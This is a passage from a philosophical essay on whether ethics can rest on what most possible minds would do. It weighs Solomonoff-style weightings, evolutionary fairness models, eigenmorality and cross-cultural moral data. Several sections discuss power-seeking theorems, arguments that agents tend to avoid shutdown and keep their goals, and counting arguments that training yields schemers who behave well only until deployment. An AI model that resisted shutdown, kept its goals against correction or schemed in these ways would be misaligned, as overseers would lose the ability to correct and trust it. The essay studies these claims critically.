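Müller makes this precise by having the machines simulate one another at random. After reading a bit, a universal machine behaves like some other machine. If we feed it random bits and consider only the machines that are still universal, we get a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be a natural weighting of machines. We could then use them to average each string's weight over all the machines.

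Müller proves that no such long-run shares exist. He constructs an endless sequence of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The walk has about a 29% chance of following this sequence forever, so it may never return to where it started. He compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

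Some smaller collections of machines do have long-run shares. In Müller's example, every machine in the collection has a reset code that makes it behave like one particular universal machine. But the shares depend on which code and which universal machine are chosen. More generally, if we rename the outputs of every machine in a collection that has long-run shares, we get another collection that has them. The renaming could swap each kind agent with a cruel counterpart, so that a majority of kind agents becomes a majority of cruel ones. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either collection.

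We can't achieve neutrality by requiring the collection to stay the same under every renaming, because infinitely many strings would then need equal weights, which is the same problem that ruled out equal counting.

Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must also fail, because someone always has to decide which string stands for which object. He does not prove this in general. One could reply that a good language has short words only for natural properties in Lewis's sense, but naturalness did not favour "helps" over "harms", so it would not determine which should have the shorter name.

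### Whether the defences of prediction carry over

Researchers who use Solomonoff's theory know about these problems but have good reasons not to worry much about them in prediction. One reason is that evidence makes up for a bad choice of machine. If the true hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of a rival's weight but gives each new observation twice the probability that the rival does, it catches up after ten observations. Sterkenburg states a general result for predictors that average over many hypotheses. If we measure errors in bits of surprise, an initial penalty of 10 bits adds at most 10 bits to the worst-case total, however long the predictor runs.

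No evidence can correct a weighting of merely possible minds, so the factor of 1,024 remains. Evidence does not help even in Leike and Hutter's example, where the agent, AIXI, observes its environment. The environment with the threat of hell looks exactly like the normal ones as long as AIXI obeys, so AIXI never learns that the threat is empty.

Another defence is to allow only machines that are simple to describe. This is meant to exclude contrived machines, since one that favours a million random bits has to contain them. But a dissenting agent can be simple. Among the eight policies, "always refuse" was as simple as "always help", and a machine that favours a simple policy needs only a few extra instructions. Leike and Hutter also point out that we would have to measure the machine's simplicity on some reference machine, so we would still have to choose that one.

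Averaging over all the machines leaves as much freedom as choosing one, because the machines' weights still have to be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that if the average includes every universal machine, the class of possible weightings is the same as before. Someone who wants to favour natural machines therefore has to specify their weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. People could still write programs in their favourite languages and translate them. This is sensible when we need a common standard for measuring errors, where small constants are harmless. For minds, an agreement would give everyone the same answer, but that answer could have been different if people had agreed on something else.

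The most principled defence is to believe only what holds on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach, and counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it does not depend on the machine. For example, anyone who has seen only 1s for long enough will be confident that the next bit is a 1, whichever machine they use.

The claim that most possible minds would help holds on every universal machine only if *every* mind that some program can describe would help. If even one would not, the construction with the first bit gives a universal machine on which that mind outweighs all the others. A majority claim that doesn't depend on the choice of machine therefore requires the same unanimity that Firth and Smith needed.

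We could require the majority to hold only on machines within *c* bits of an agreed one in both directions. The odds between two groups can then change by a factor of at most 4^*c*. When *c* is 10, a majority is sure to remain one if the dissenters have less than about a millionth of the weight. When *c* is 100, they must have less than about one part in 10⁶⁰. Someone might find an argument that dissenters are this rare, but it would have to be about minds, because the invariance theorem doesn't show how rare they are.

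### Why simplicity should count

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, we would still need a reason to give simpler minds more weight in ethics. Occam's razor is a principle about which hypotheses to believe, and a possible mind is not a hypothesis. It would be odd if a mind's values had less authority because the mind takes longer to describe.

Appealing to Occam's razor is controversial even where it seems most appropriate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure performance across many environments, but rejects their use of the razor to justify the weights. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method predicts well. The method succeeds in the long run because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and it would still succeed if the weights had nothing to do with simplicity.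 We could replace the fair coin with a biased one and get the same class of predictors. The fair coin gives programs of equal length equal weight, which again applies the principle of indifference, this time to strings of bits.

One could defend simplicity more modestly by pointing out that the weights in an infinite list have to get small eventually and that there are only finitely many short descriptions. Both points are true, but they don't determine how fast the weights should fall. Suppose one helper has a complexity of 10 bits and 2,000 refusers have 20 bits each. If the weight halves with every extra bit, the refusers have about 66% of the total. If it falls to a quarter with every extra bit, the helper has 99.8%.

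This weighting also raises moral worries. A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits to write down, so a person who remembers one could have about a ten-billionth of the weight of an otherwise identical person who has forgotten it. A defender can answer that the people who remember a number, one for each possible number, together have about the same weight as the person who has forgotten. The defender can also say that weight measures a group's share of possible minds, not how much anyone's suffering matters. I think this answers the worry about telephone numbers.

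Weighting minds by simplicity gives less weight to those with complex values. Someone who cares separately about friendship, fairness, knowledge and beauty may take many more bits to describe than someone who cares only about pleasure. If the extra concerns take 50 bits, it would take about 10¹⁵ minds of that complexity to equal the weight of the one hedonist. The weighting could therefore count against human values because there are many of them, and having many values is not obviously a defect.

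### Kindness with a minus sign

It is also unclear whether simple minds would be kind. The simplest programs presumably describe agents that do nothing or repeat one action, and most people would exclude these because they cannot reflect. Among agents that can reflect, a kind one needs some description of what is good for others, and a cruel one needs the same description with a minus sign. An agent that cares only about paperclips or itself might not need that description at all, so simplicity could favour indifference over both kindness and cruelty.

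Suppose each agent consists of a goal and a rule for pursuing it, and an instruction of *r* bits reverses the goal. Putting this instruction in front of any program for a kind agent gives a program for its cruel counterpart, and vice versa. Each group therefore has at least 2^(−*r*) times the weight of the other, so the shorter the instruction, the closer their weights must be.

Bauwens and colleagues describe a general way to design a machine on which a chosen operation adds little to the length of a description, and their method applies here. If the first bit is 1, the new machine runs the old machine on the remaining bits. If the first bit is 0, it reverses the goal of whatever agent the remaining bits describe. No agent becomes more than one bit more complex, but reversing a goal now adds only one bit. On this machine, neither kind agents nor cruel agents can have more than twice the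 other group's total weight. If agents that are neither kind nor cruel have at least a quarter of the total weight, neither group can have a majority.

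## Theorems about what most goal-directed agents do

If every goal has the same weight as its reverse, kind agents cannot be in the majority, and neither can cruel ones. But symmetries between goals can also lead most agents to act alike in some ways, because agents with different goals may have to do the same things first. Researchers who study artificial agents have proved theorems showing this for a whole family of weightings.

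### Going left or right

Suppose an agent has to go left or right. Going left leads to outcome A, while going right lets it choose between B and C. The agent goes wherever it can get its favourite outcome, and it never values two outcomes equally. Each outcome comes first in two of the six possible rankings, so the agent goes right under four of them.

To get a majority from this, we have to assume that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change an agent's weight. If we swap A and B in an agent's goals, for example, the resulting agent must have the same weight as the original. All six rankings then have equal weight, and agents that go right have 2/3 of the total. The assumption still allows infinitely many weightings. Some agents might value their outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, and others at 10, 9 and 0. We can give the first kind far more or far less weight than the second, and agents that go right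 still have 2/3 of the total.

An election with many districts works similarly. A candidate who gets two thirds of the vote in every district gets two thirds overall, however many people live in each. Here, each district is a group of goals that differ only in which outcome gets which value. Going right is best for the same share of goals in every group, so we don't have to decide how much weight to give each group.

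### What the theorem says

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider environments with finitely many states, where actions move the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being there. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less if the agent is impatient.

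Permuting a reward function means assigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues call the set of all permuted versions an *orbit*, which corresponds to a district in the election. They say "most reward functions favour going right" when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour right over left as favour left over right, so ties are allowed. But if going right also offers something that no copy of the left side provides and that is uniquely best for some goal, then more members favour right than left in at least one orbit.

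The theorem applies when the part of the environment on the right contains a copy of the part on the left. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Pairing works here because each orbit is finite. It proved nothing about infinite lists of minds, where we could match each kind agent with a thousand cruel ones.

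Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a state's power by the best reward the agent could expect from then on, averaged over reward functions and adjusted for discounting. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

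An agent that is shut down or killed is usually in a state it can't leave. Turner and colleagues show that, for any given state of this kind, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else if agents care only about their average reward in the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost stays dead, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

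Two claims can each hold for most reward distributions without both holding for most of them. In one of the paper's environments, most distributions give shutdown less power than a room on the left, and most give the left room less power than a room on the right. Different distributions can make up these two majorities, so most may not agree with the whole ordering. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

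### Agents that do not maximise

Real agents rarely follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. Its simplest example is a version of Pac-Man in which the player can go left to a ghost or right to a cherry or an apple. The paper gives each decision rule adjustable settings, such as a reward function. A rule is *retargetable* if, whenever its settings lead to the ghost, we can permute them so that they lead to fruit. If we can do this in *n* ways for each setting that leads to the ghost, and no two results are the same, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost.

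This condition is easy to meet. One of their rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Another picks one of the three outcomes at random. An agent that always chose the outcome it valued *least* would also qualify, because the worst outcome is on the right in four of the six rankings. So agents that choose their favourite outcome, their least favourite or one at random all go to the right two thirds of the time. This majority arises because two of the three outcomes are on the right, and it isn't evidence that the agents have all recognised the same reason.

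Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" rule, which isn't retargetable because it goes to the ghost whatever its settings. A mind could be stubborn in the same way about acting morally. Campolo thinks any conscious agent would act morally if it had the right knowledge, whatever it wanted at first. If that is true, permuting the agent's initial goals would not change how it acts once it has that knowledge, and the theorem would not apply to that choice.

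### When one outcome becomes three

The 2/3 majority also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose A is a holiday by the sea and we now distinguish three beaches. There are now five outcomes, and if relabelling them still makes no difference, each is the favourite of a fifth of the agents by weight. Only 2/5 of the agents then go right and 3/5 go left, although the choice between left and right is the same as before.

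We could treat the three beaches as one outcome on the grounds that agents don't care which one they visit. Relabelling would then have to move all three together, and the figure for going right would return to 2/3. This assumption is sensible for human tourists, but some possible mind could care intensely about any difference between two beaches, even a single grain of sand. Splitting outcomes is much like adding clones to an election, and in both cases we need to know which differences to ignore.

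Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the same idea to shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this result, teaching artificial agents about Dreamland would remove the danger that the theorem was supposed to reveal. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it abandons the way of counting that made most reward functions seem to disfavour shutdown.

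A defender can reply that Dreamland is contrived and that a living agent does have more options than a dead one. The claim about options is true if outcomes include only what happens to the agent. But many people care about what happens after they die, and a mother who dies to save her child cares whether the child survives. If goals can be about anything that happens in the world, death is compatible with a vast number of outcomes. We can treat it as a single outcome only by assuming that agents don't care about the differences between them.

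### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers agents whose desires can concern anything about the world, including which choice they make. He imagines a highly intelligent agent called Sia and samples her desires at random under three conditions: every possible world has the same expected value for her, she is as likely to value a world a given amount above that level as the same amount below it, and knowing how much she values one world gives us no information about how much she values another.

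Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. This holds for any weighting that meets the three conditions, so it is also a robust result. It is compatible with the majority for going right. In the small case, the agent has three possible plans: go left, go right for B, or go right for C. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but going right has the majority because two of the three plans involve it.

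Gallow finds three ways in which Sia's choices are nevertheless biased.

- **Certainty.** She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if her desires follow a bell curve. An act with a certain outcome can be as good as the outcome itself, while an act that might lead to either of two outcomes is worth something in between. Acts with certain outcomes therefore come first more often, and also last more often. In one of his examples with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.
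- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can choose between *a* and *b* if she keeps her desires, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. She then compares one possible result of changing with the better of two results of keeping. If her values for all three have the same distribution, she keeps her desires 2/3 of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the choice between left and right.
- **Later choices.** If a game offers her one prize today and a different one on each of the next four days, only one of the five plans takes today's prize. She will usually wait.

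These biases make some choices more likely than others, but not necessarily likely. Gallow compares them to people's preference for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He also proves that in a choice between *n* acts, random desires favour each act with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1). With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being favoured.

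A preference for later choices can also favor risking death. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are chosen at random, she is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because most of her plans involve playing at least once.

In an online discussion, Gallow says that two of the biases can conflict. Plans that involve seeking power may be more numerous but may also leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which bias would be stronger. He says critics should question how he spreads probabilities over desires, and asks which distribution they would use instead. One could answer that desires tend to come in clusters. Anyone who wants one drowning stranger to live probably wants others to live too, which violates the independence condition. But we would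 then have to choose the clusters, and someone could just as easily assume that desires for strangers to suffer occur together.

### Whether the goals could easily have been different

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling a result true of "most" goals gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some members may be more likely to occur than others. For instance, the designers of artificial agents usually try to specify good goals. Without information about which goals are more likely, Turner and colleagues think we should expect an arbitrary goal to favour power.

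Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by permuting its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her. If we also add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping comes first in only a quarter of the permutations instead of half. But adding crimes to the list does not make it more likely that he would have become a criminal, because his values depend on factors such as his upbringing and capacity to learn, not on the number of crimes available.

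This is a good objection to using the theorem in a forecast. Someone who counts merely possible minds could reply that Thorstad's criminal counterparts are possible, however unlikely, and that each counts as much as he does. But this reply makes the count less relevant to ethics. If we could make helping less popular just by thinking of more crimes, it is hard to see why its popularity should bear on whether it is right.

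Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He concludes that the claim has at least some truth, but that it might not help us much to predict what agents will do, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they provide. For example, a large fortune and a high public office each make things possible that the other does not.

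### The dispute over counting arguments

A less formal argument also relies on what most possible goals would lead artificial agents to do. It concludes that we should expect training to produce a schemer, an agent that behaves well in training only to pursue some other goal later. The reasoning is that almost any goal could give an agent a reason to scheme, so there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion we know is false.

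Their example is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems out of 100 million. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways get nearly every problem wrong. Such networks do well on problems they have never seen, although we would expect them to fail if we counted each way equally. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, so bad solutions can be found, but ordinary training tends to avoid them.

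Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which they think is false in general. They also think an artificial agent is unlikely to have a separate component that could hold any goal while the rest of the agent stayed the same. In their view, talk of goals describes patterns of behaviour. If they are right about minds in general, permuting goals while keeping everything else fixed may not produce a natural set of alternatives.

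Several commenters replied that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones, so if we count settings, we should expect networks to generalise. One commenter agreed that some measure is always necessary, but claimed that artificial agents would care about different things from humans on every measure that seems reasonable. Another asked what the counting added if simplicity determined the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, for example, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

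*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* continued the dispute in May 2026, comparing counting goals to Bertrand's problem about chords. Its author thinks that describing complex minds by their goals can distort their proportions, much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities, unless we build in very specific information to favour them. The author answered that this was itself a counting argument. A vanishingly small fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet legs are common because animals come from selection and not from a random draw. The author still agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence.

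The success of trained networks is evidence about which solutions training finds, but it doesn't show that bad solutions are rarer than good ones. Belrose and Pope's argument depends on the bad ones being more numerous. So someone who wanted to define morality by counting possible minds could accept everything they say about training. But neither side of the dispute helps that person much. If Belrose and Pope are right, we should not draw conclusions from such counts. If their critics are right, human values belong to a tiny minority under every reasonable measure, and humans presumably wouldn't recognise an ethics based on the majority.

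### Shared means without shared ends

The theorems do show that a majority claim can hold without anyone choosing a single weighting. Some of these majorities can also survive when the symmetry is only approximate. In the case with three outcomes, going right keeps its majority as long as no ranking has twice the weight of another. With a million outcomes on the right and one on the left, going right would keep its majority unless the rankings that put one outcome first had at least a million times the total weight of those that put another first. A simplicity weighting could exceed even that ratio if favouring A took a little over 20 bits less to describe than favouring any other outcome.

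The same symmetry means that most agents can't share a particular end. If relabelling outcomes makes no difference, each outcome is the favourite of an equal share of agents. With ten outcomes, that share is 10%. Any nine of the outcomes include the favourites of 90% of agents, but all those agents have in common is that they don't favour the tenth.

Some moral realists would reject the symmetry for this reason. On Dai's first alternative, intelligent beings discover what everyone should value and come to value it. Their goals after reflection would then favour some outcomes over others, and hardly any agents would have the permuted versions of those goals. Giving all the permuted goals equal weight therefore assumes that reflection does not have this effect. The theorems are no evidence against moral convergence, because they leave out the process that is supposed to produce it.

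A morality could instead be built from the shared means, so that staying alive and keeping one's options open are good because they help most agents, but which means are worth pursuing would still depend on an agent's other ends, which the symmetry leaves completely open. An agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments of this kind also need an account of what it is for something to promote a goal.

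Agents can also seek the same means and still be enemies. Street's Caligula needs to stay alive to torture people, and his victims need to stay alive for almost any purpose of their own. They would all belong to the majority that avoids death, but each would want their own survival, and the theorems give Caligula no reason to want his victims to survive.

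## Evidence from evolution and from the minds we can observe

Real agents get their goals from evolution, upbringing and training, not by permutation, and these processes produce some types of mind far more often than others. We could therefore weight each type of mind by how often real processes produce it. This weighting doesn't require a reference machine, and evidence can correct it, because how often evolution produces kind minds seems to be a question of fact. But it supports a narrower claim. A mind that nothing ever produces gets no weight, so the claim is about most minds that tend to arise, not most possible minds.

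### Dividing a cake

Some of the best-known models of how moral behaviour might arise come from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), he imagines two people who find a cake that neither has a special claim to. Each writes down the share they want and gives the note to a referee. If the claims add up to more than 100%, the referee eats the cake. Otherwise, both people get what they claimed. Almost everyone would claim half, and when researchers asked people to divide a dollar between them, all of them split it evenly.

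Self-interest alone doesn't explain this. If you claim two thirds and I claim one third, neither of us can do better by changing our claim alone. Any two positive claims that add up to 100% are stable in this sense. It doesn't help to suppose that we choose the shares first and then toss a coin to decide who gets which. If I care only about how much cake I can expect, a split of 99% and 1% is as good as an equal one, since I expect half the cake either way.

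Skyrms therefore asks which claims would survive in an evolving population. Individuals meet at random, each always makes the same claim, and those who get more cake have more offspring. If everyone claims 60%, nobody gets anything, and a mutant who claims 35% does better. If everyone claims 30%, a mutant who claims slightly more does better. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) note in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that claiming half is the only strategy that, once everyone uses it, leaves any small group of mutants worse off than the natives.

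This doesn't mean that a population will end up there. Suppose people can be modest (claim 1/3), fair (claim 1/2) or greedy (claim 2/3). The model uses the *replicator dynamics*, a rule from biology that can also describe people imitating whoever is successful:

new share of a strategy = old share × (its average payoff / the population's average payoff)

Modest people always get 1/3 of the cake. Greedy people get 2/3 when they meet someone modest and nothing otherwise. Fair people get 1/2 unless they meet someone greedy, in which case they get nothing. In a population that is 40% modest, 30% greedy and 30% fair, the average payoffs are 0.33, 0.27 and 0.35. Fair people do best, and their share rises to 33% in the next generation. But if the population starts out 50% modest, 40% greedy and 10% fair, fair people get only 0.30, while the others get 0.33. Fair people then die out, and the population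 settles at half modest and half greedy. Everyone there gets a third of a cake on average, because greedy people get nothing when they meet one another.

Alexander and Skyrms simulated populations in which people divide ten dimes. Of 100,000 randomly chosen starting populations, 62,209 ended with everyone claiming five dimes, and 27,469 ended with some people claiming four and others six. Nearly all the rest ended with a less equal mixture. When they changed how finely people could divide the money, between 57% and 63% of starting populations led to fair division.

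### What the 62% depends on

The 62% majority comes from simulations that give every starting mixture the same chance, which is the principle of indifference again, so it isn't by itself evidence that most evolutionary histories lead to fairness. Skyrms, *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, proves that a population in the three-strategy game always becomes fair if more than 70% of it is fair to begin with. Such populations make up only 9% of the possible mixtures, measured by area on a triangular diagram. We could still expect nearly every history to end in fairness if we thought early populations were usually like this, or none if we thought that nobody was fair at first and that no fair mutants appeared later.

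There is a fact about which starting points were common in the human past, even if we never discover it, but there may be no such fact about all the histories that could have happened. We would then face the same problem as with merely possible minds.

The result also depends on which claims people can make. With nine coins that nobody can split, a person can't claim exactly half, so the population can't settle on equal division. It also matters whether we count histories or people. In the populations that settle on claims of four and six dimes, the average payoff is four, compared with five in the fair ones. If populations grew in proportion to their income, fair people would make up about 69% of everyone in the final populations, although only 62% of the histories ended in fairness.

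A third option is to count how much time a population spends in each state. If people occasionally try a different claim by mistake, enough simultaneous mistakes can move a population from an unequal mixture to fair division, and moving it back takes more of them. The economist Peyton Young proved that the long-run share of time a population spends in fair division approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. But reaching fair division can take a very long time. In the stable mixture of fours and sixes, a third of the population claims six, and claiming five yields more on average than claiming four only if fewer than a fifth claim six. In a population of 10,000, about 3,333 people would claim six, and 1,334 of them would have to switch to five at the same time. If each of the 3,333 had a 1% chance of switching in a given generation, we would expect about 33 to switch.

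### Who meets whom

Skyrms had a way to avoid choosing a weighting over starting points. So far, people have met at random, but they might be more likely to meet others like themselves. If a share *x* of the population uses some strategy, let the chance that one of these people meets another be

*x* + *e*(1 − *x*)

where *e* measures how far like meets like. With *e* = 0.2, a greedy person in a population that is 30% greedy meets another greedy person 44% of the time. This hurts the greedy and helps the fair. Skyrms shows that every population that includes some fair people then becomes entirely fair. This is a robust majority claim about histories, as long as we ignore starting populations with no fair people in them.

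D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why individuals would tend to meet others who behave as they do. Relatives tend to live near each other, which could explain this for genetic evolution, but Skyrms wanted his account to cover culture too. If people choose whom to deal with, the fair have a reason to seek each other out, the greedy have a reason to avoid each other, and the modest have no reason to care. In the model D'Arms and colleagues built to test this, many starting populations again ended up half modest and half greedy when only the fair sought out their own kind. When the greedy also avoided one another, the set of starting points that led to this outcome grew by about 67%. It grew by roughly another 13% when being choosy carried a penalty, which the modest avoid.

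Skyrms replied that small changes to the equations of his model with *e* = 0.2 do not affect the result, and that several of his results hold for a large class of rules under which successful strategies spread. Both points are correct, but letting greedy players avoid each other is not a small change. Schamehom (2006), in *The Viability of Skyrms' Divide the Cake Model*, reviews several of the critics' models and finds that unequal division generally persists in a substantial number of cases.

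Alexander and Skyrms got a much stronger result by giving people fixed neighbours. They placed 10,000 people on a square grid, where each played against the eight people around them and then copied the most successful neighbour. To check whether copying the best could explain the difference, they also ran a version in which everyone got eight new random neighbours each generation.

| Final claims | Strangers, replicator dynamics | New neighbours each generation | Fixed neighbours |
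|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| 4 and 6 | 27.5% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 and 7 | 8.8% | 5.5% | 0% |
| More unequal | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Fairness spreads on the grid because people at the edge of a fair group copy the fair people, who earn more. A fair person just behind the edge has eight fair neighbours and earns 40 dimes. A person on the other side who claims six gets nothing from their three fair neighbours, and earns only 30 dimes even if the other five are modest. The population took about 16 generations on average to become fair, and it failed only when it started with fewer than 17 fair people.

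*Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* also uses a spatial model in answering D'Arms and colleagues. The model gives good reason to expect equal division where people live among fixed neighbours. But someone who wants to know what most histories lead to now has to say how many of them contain fixed neighbours, which means weighting ways of life instead of starting populations.

It is also unclear how much of morality the models cover. D'Arms and colleagues doubt that claiming half the cake has much to do with a concept of justice. Volkov reports in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* that critics complain such simulations do not specify what they are supposed to explain. Volkov thinks this can be fixed by treating morality as a matter of emotions and describing those emotions by what they do. As the models stand, an egoist who expected everyone else to claim half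 would also claim half, so a population can agree completely on what to do without anyone caring about fairness.

The models also assume that the two people are in the same position. D'Arms and colleagues suggest looking at how social carnivores divide their prey. They found no research on this in a brief search, but they report, from watching many nature documentaries, that lions, at least, do not usually share equally.

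### Weighting agents by the company they keep

We could give more weight to those who treat others well, instead of counting everyone equally, but we would then seem to need to define treating others well before we could start counting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests a way around this in his 2014 essay *Eigenmorality*. He starts with the idea that a moral person cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This looks circular, but so does the idea behind Google's original ranking of web pages, that a page is important if important pages link to it.

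The solution in both cases is to start with equal scores and keep updating them. Everyone begins with the same number of morality credits. In each round, a person gains credits for cooperating with others, and gains more if those others have more credits. The scores eventually settle into fixed proportions. In mathematical terms, if *M* is a table of how nice each person is to each other person and *s* is the list of scores, the process looks for a list that satisfies

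*M s* = *λ s*

for the largest possible number *λ*. Such a list is called an eigenvector.

Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tested two versions on simple programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with one another. Both versions scored the same behaviour. In "eigenjesus", niceness runs from 0 to 1, so being nice to a bad person never lowers your score. In "eigenmoses", it runs from −1 to 1, so you lose points for being nice to bad people and gain points for refusing to cooperate with them. The program that never cooperated came last in both rankings. The program that always cooperated came first under eigenjesus but below the median under eigenmoses, where the top program retaliated only after its partner had refused to cooperate twice in a row.

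Aaronson's most serious worry concerns minorities. Suppose 98 people are always nice to each other and always cruel to the other two, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The two are nice to each other and cruel to the 98. Under eigenjesus, each of the 98 gains credits from 97 people in the first round and each of the two from only one, so their scores are in the ratio 97 to 1. After the second round the ratio is 9,409 to 1. Under eigenmoses, the scores settle at +1 for each of the 98 and −1 for each of the two. Both methods therefore rate the persecutors as good and their victims as bad.

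The eigenmoses equation also holds if we reverse every sign, so that the two victims score +1 and their persecutors −1. The process reaches the original solution instead because everyone starts with equal credits and there are more persecutors than victims. So in this case the persecutors are still rated good because they are the larger group, even though eigenmorality seems more discerning than a headcount.

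Aaronson does not think eigenmorality can be the ultimate basis of morality, because choosing between versions of it is itself a moral judgment. He credits this point to the novelist Rebecca Goldstein, who has Plato make it to a Google employee. Aaronson adds that Google's ranking was very useful even though its engineers needed some prior idea of importance to design it. That is a good defence of eigenmorality as a tool, but someone who hopes to derive morality from the agreement of minds can't rely on a prior idea of morality to choose the formula.

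### Bees, lions and other histories

Skyrms varied the starting population but always used the same cake. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street considers larger differences between evolutionary histories. She argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. For example, we think we have strong reasons to protect our children, and creatures that tend to protect their young leave more descendants. If we had evolved to live more like lions or social insects, our basic values would probably have been very different. Darwin had already suggested in *The Descent of Man* that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

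Street presents a dilemma for moral realists, who believe in stance-independent moral truths. If evolution had nothing to do with those truths, it could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived better because they recognised moral truths. But Street thinks it is simpler to say that caring for one's children leads to more surviving children, whether or not anyone ought to care for them.

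Even if a thousand species independently came to value their offspring, selection would explain their agreement, which weakens it as evidence of what is objectively moral. This doesn't weaken the view that morality consists in what most possible minds would do, but Street's examples imply that, on that view, morality depends on how many evolutionary histories are like ours and how many are like those of bees.

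A realist can reply that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which we can use to correct our inherited values. Natural selection presumably did not favour concern for distant strangers or farm animals, yet many people have come to it by reflection. Street answers that when we reflect on one value, we judge it by others that evolution has also influenced. Neither side can settle this by looking only at humans. Reflective descendants of bees or lions would be better evidence. If they gave up killing their siblings or their rivals' cubs after thinking it over, selection would not be an obvious explanation.

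Even on Earth, we would have to decide what to count. Insects vastly outnumber mammals, so they would dominate a count of individuals. We could exclude them because they can't reflect on their values, but that would exclude almost every animal except humans.

### Agreement in sixty societies

The largest body of evidence about reflective minds therefore concerns different human societies. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory led them to seven kinds of behaviour that they expected people everywhere to consider good:

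- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting others' property

They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages that described any of these behaviours in moral terms. Of the 962 moral judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly from others, because it showed that he was not afraid of them. Even there, people seem to have valued bravery more than property.

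This is much better evidence than a philosopher's impression that people everywhere agree, and Curry and his colleagues chose the seven behaviours in advance rather than searching for a description that would fit everyone. But not every behaviour appeared in the records of every society, and if an ethnographer wrote nothing about property, the omission did not count against the theory. The study also measured whether people thought each behaviour was good, not how they ranked the seven. Two societies can both value helping relatives and dividing things fairly, and still disagree about whether an official should give his nephew a job.

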